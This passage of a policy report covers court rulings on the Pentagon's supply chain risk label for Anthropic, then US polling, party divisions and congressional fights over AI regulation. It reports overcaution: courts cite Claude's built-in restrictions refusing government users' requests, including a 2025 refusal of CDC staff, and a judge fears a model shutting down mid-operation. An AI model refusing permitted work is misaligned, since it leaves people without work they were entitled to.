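Finally, Lin held that Hegseth had misused the statute. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The process was also defective. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was responsible for research and engineering, wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.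 Two days after the date on his memo, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said he thought they were "very close."

Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth's other finding rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under that act can go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, three judges on that court refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights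 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September, in case No. 26-1049, the same judges ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use was a risk covered by the statute. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

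The majority found no retaliation. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

The worry about built-in restrictions is reasonable, because nobody can fully predict when a language model will refuse a request. Training that discourages a model from helping to kill people could also make it refuse permitted military tasks. But one incident the government relied on is weak evidence, because it involved the commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work. In that incident, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government also conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier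 than any other "black box" model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic "did fall" within it, but this summary almost certainly omits a "not", since she would otherwise have agreed with the majority on that point. Whitford (2026) reported that she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. The judges' disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee.

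### Why the two courts could differ

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings, and the § 3252 finding | The § 4713 exclusion |
| Who must pose the risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main danger considered | Deliberate sabotage | Restrictions that make Claude fail during an operation |
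| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |

The wording of the 2018 act helped the Pentagon because it did not require officials to call an American company an adversary. They still had to show a risk of sabotage, malicious functions or some other manipulation of the product. An openly stated contract term does not easily fit any of these, so the definition is the weakest part of the majority's ruling.

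Lin also reviewed much broader measures than the D.C. Circuit did. Trump's order covered agencies with no military role, and Hegseth's announcement covered business unrelated to defence. Distrust of Claude in combat can't explain either measure. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, for which a security reason is easier to believe.

The courts do disagree about motive, and the timing doesn't settle it because Amodei refused the terms and criticised them in the same statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and tied it to the contract terms, which supports the majority's view. But newspapers were already covering the dispute by then, and Michael's memo lists Anthropic's publicity among the reasons for the finding. The refusal and the criticism probably both mattered. The refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon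 wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth told contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court does not appear to have answered by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

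The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment.

Meanwhile, Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated dealings with defence contractors, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems. Michael said in June that the department was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reported. Even if Anthropic wins the rehearing, it may not get its Pentagon work back.

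### What "woke" referred to

Trump's 2025 order on "woke AI" concerns the content of a model's answers, especially about race and sex, while Anthropic's two limits concern what people do with the model. In his memo, Michael mentioned possible "hidden biases" in Claude but gave no example of a slanted answer. The limits were also part of Anthropic's usage policy, and OMB requires vendors to provide such a policy under the "woke AI" order.

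Hegseth had already connected ideology and usage limits in one passage of his January strategy, which rejected models with ideological "tuning" and called for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military action. In his February post he attacked Anthropic's "corporate virtue-signaling", "Silicon Valley ideology" and "effective altruism", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members have long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. GSA said it was rejecting "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

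"Woke" therefore described the company's supposed motives more than anything Claude did. People who use the word this way might say it has always meant an unelected elite imposing its morals on everyone else, whether about race or weapons. The complaint is coherent, but a vendor can't answer it by improving its product. Even if Claude had passed every test of political neutrality, Anthropic would still have been "woke" in this sense for refusing the contract term.

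The government's treatment of Grok makes "woke" look even less like a standard for judging models. GSA offered Grok to every agency despite its antisemitic posts, while Trump banned Anthropic from every agency over terms that had nothing to do with political slant. This contrast is better evidence of unequal treatment than the Grok deal alone, but it does not prove that officials applied the "woke AI" order selectively, because they did not rely on that order against Anthropic.

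### Whether the limits were political judgements

The limits could still be political without being "woke". When a machine may kill and how closely a government may watch its citizens are questions about the use of state power, which democracies normally leave to people voters can remove. Amodei's own explanations support this argument. He wrote that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", which is an opinion about whether the law is good enough. Anthropic also said dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Reliability can't fully explain the surveillance limit, since a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective.

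If a company refused to let agencies use its model to enforce environmental law because it considered that law an attack on property rights, many of Anthropic's supporters would call the refusal ideological. And because only a few companies make the most capable models, a restriction they all adopted would work much like a law that nobody had voted for.

Anthropic's defenders can reply that "all lawful uses" is also a political choice. It leaves the limits to the executive branch's reading of laws that Congress mostly wrote before such models existed. The weapons limit also depends on a factual claim about Claude's reliability, which the Pentagon could check by running the model through simulated battles and counting how often it selected a civilian target. Officials would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable in war, but a manufacturer that expects its product to fail at a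 task can reasonably refuse to sell it for that task.

This reply is convincing for weapons but less so for surveillance, where Anthropic's limit is largely a political judgement about civil liberties, though not a particularly left-wing one. The libertarian Cato Institute supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of retired senior military officers.

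Anthropic's limits are not a veto, even if they are called political. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch to one.

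## What voters, parties and Congress make of the two frames

Most American voters want AI to be safe and also want the United States to lead in it. They treat the two goals as opposites mainly when a pollster makes them choose. Politicians are more divided, and members of both parties disagree among themselves.

### What Americans say about AI in general

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast".

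AP-NORC also asked people to rate possible government goals separately. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition, and Democrats put more on the environment.

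The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose a middle answer. An October survey of 2,545 adults by Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post offered no middle answer, and 57 percent called AI bad for society while 42 percent called it good. The two surveys asked different questions, but the comparison suggests that many people in the middle lean towards a favourable view if they have to pick a side.

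More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys, though not in every group or on every question. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that Republicans called AI good for society by 51 to 47 percent, and that Americans overall split 50 to 49 on AI's effect on them personally.

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction vary even more. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in September, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the ABC News poll, only 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction (40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans). *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought extinction was likely. These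 figures don't contradict each other, because people can worry about a disaster without expecting it, but a politician who quotes only one can mislead.

Quinnipiac found that 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents harming it. The majority's worry is closer to the national security sense of "safety" than to loss of control.

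### Safety or staying ahead of China

Several pollsters have asked voters some version of the choice that politicians describe. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) covers Change Research's April survey of 2,702 registered voters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters from the previous December. Politico's *Poll* (2026), from May, separates Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement from those who don't, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a later Politico poll. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a September online survey of 1,007 likely voters.

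| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation | 76 to 12 percent for safety; Republicans 73 to 18 |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | For or against independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86 to 9 percent for |
| Fox News (Balara), December 2025 | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 for care |
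| Change Research (Swartz), April 2026 | Whether to have stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, May 2026 | Safe, well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or beating China even with fewer safeguards | MAGA Trump voters 42 to 42; 54 percent of other Trump voters for safety |
| Politico (Goddard), September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity | Split |

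Support for caution seems to shrink as poll questions make its downside clearer. Hardly anyone opposes "safety" when the alternative is "innovation", with no mention of a rival or a loss. The Fox question mentions China, but its cautious option doesn't include the United States falling behind. Politico's does, and the most committed Trump supporters split evenly on it.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The pollsters asked different people at different times, and MAGA voters are only some of the Republicans in the *Trump and AI* survey. That survey also used web panels, and Roser left out polls of panels that anyone can join because they can be badly biased. An experiment would isolate the effect of wording by randomly splitting one sample in half and giving each half a different version of the question. Hoes and Gilardi ran a similar experiment with headlines about catastrophe,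 but they tested whether one fear displaces another, not whether mentioning China makes people accept fewer rules.

Pollsters can also word a question to favor caution. In 2024 TIME reported that 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing ahead. The cautious option included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so it offered national security as well as safety.

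The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned that poll, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for regulation and chose the options, but Quinnipiac's results were similar. Thirty percent of its respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

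Most Americans still think it is at least somewhat important for the United States to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats. Another 34 percent called it somewhat important, which brings the total to 77 percent. That is close to the 79 percent who told Gallup that it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. There is a majority in the Pew survey only if the "somewhat important" answers are counted. Answers differed more by age than by party, with 56 percent of people over 64 calling leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

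Pew also found that 36 percent of Americans thought China was ahead in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. Estimates based on model tests put the United States several months ahead. So politicians who warn about losing the lead are often talking to people who think China already has it.

### Republicans

The Republican argument for speed comes mainly from Trump, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. They say a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back while China catches up. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has promoted a federal framework that he says draws on ideas from both parties.

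Other Republicans have different concerns. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee focuses on protecting children, and musicians whose voices AI can copy. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has sponsored bills to keep AI companions away from minors and to make companies report jobs lost to AI. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objects to the federal government overriding the states, and tried and failed to pass an AI "bill of rights". The administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed a safety and transparency bill by state representative Doug Fiefia. Fiefia complained to Politico about "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems.

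Republican voters are closer to this second group than Trump's policy is. Only 13 percent of Trump voters in Politico's May poll wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best, but he also thought they didn't want to "shut the whole thing down".

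### Democrats

Democrats disagree more about what to regulate first than about whether to regulate. In California, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener wrote a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it, arguing that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. A year later, he signed a milder bill by Wiener that relies mostly on disclosure.

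Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, signed his state's law on algorithmic discrimination but said publicly that he had reservations about its effect on innovation. He later supported a federal pause on state AI laws. Senator Ed Markey puts civil rights first and has proposed a federal ban on discriminatory algorithms in areas such as jobs and housing. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has focused on workers and called for a halt to new data centres.

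A Democrat who favours "AI safety" may be concerned about catastrophes, as Wiener is, or about hiring filters, as Markey is. Democrats in Congress are united against replacing state laws with weaker federal ones. Politico reported that by May 2026 many Democrats preferred to wait and see whether they would win power in November.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Congress's clearest vote on the competitiveness argument came in the summer of 2025. In May the House narrowly passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's main tax and spending bill, with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. The clause would have preempted those laws, meaning that federal law would override them, with almost no federal rules to replace them.

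Cruz led the effort in the Senate. Budget rules let Republicans pass the bill with a simple majority only if its provisions mainly concerned money, so Cruz tied the pause to federal broadband funding. Supporters said start-ups couldn't comply with fifty sets of rules and China had no such problem. The complaint about overlapping laws is fair, but few of the laws at stake would have delayed a frontier model.

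Opponents mostly raised concerns other than China. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the loss of state authority, and forty attorneys general from both parties warned that consumers would lose protection. Child safety groups feared that states would be unable to act against harmful chatbots. Blackburn wanted to keep Tennessee's 2024 law against copying a performer's voice without permission.

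On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and exempt laws on child safety and people's likenesses. But a law was exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics quickly pointed out that a company could argue that almost any serious child safety rule did so. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying that until Congress passed its own protections, it couldn't block states from "standing in the gap to protect vulnerable Americans from harm".

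The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it. The tally overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the clause also voted to remove it after the deal collapsed. But they could not find a majority even for the shorter pause. Arguments about "safety" in the consumer sense, meaning protection for children and performers, had proved much more useful against the China argument than fear of catastrophe, and they gave conservatives a reason to vote with Democrats.

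### Later attempts at preemption

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn, looking for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December 2025, and Trump signed his order on state AI laws days later.

In March 2026 Kratsios still hoped to pass a federal framework that year. Democrats objected to its protections, and Republicans such as DeSantis objected to its effect on the states. Congress does not appear to have passed a general preemption law by early December 2026.

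Supporters of preemption can cite Politico's May poll, in which 59 percent of Trump voters and 51 percent of Kamala Harris voters wanted the federal government to set the rules for AI. About a quarter of each group preferred the states. Yet overriding state laws was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute survey. These results are compatible, because voters can want national rules and still want to keep state rules until the national ones exist. Blackburn had made much the same argument on the Senate floor.

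### The midterm campaign

The AI industry had far more money for the 2026 elections than it had spent on earlier ones. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. It wants a single national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a frontier safety law and was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports safety rules and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party.

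The AI industry's midterm spending did not obviously make its case more popular. Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) described a possible conflict for candidates who accepted help from industries that many voters distrust. In late September, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

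Neither party had a secure advantage on AI. A Fox News poll in April put Democrats ahead by 51 to 46 percent, within the margin of error (Fox News, *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce*, 2026). A New York Times/Siena poll in September gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll that let people reject both parties found that 39 percent trusted neither, 23 percent trusted Democrats more and 21 percent Republicans.

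Democrats won both houses by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, treated AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates in both parties talking about jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots. It expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubted that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It thought the industry's groups had done badly and the pro-safety groups well.

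The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because candidates can talk about an issue a great deal without changing many votes. Polls support Transformer on that point. In the survey that Jain described, only 6 percent of voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it. The groups' records are also weak evidence about public opinion. Committees choose which races to enter, and any group that backed Republicans in close contests would have lost many of them in such a year, whatever it said about AI.

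Democrats will control committees, hearings and subpoenas from January 2027, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A law the president opposes would therefore need many Republican votes, most likely from members who, like Hawley, worry about AI's effects on children and jobs.
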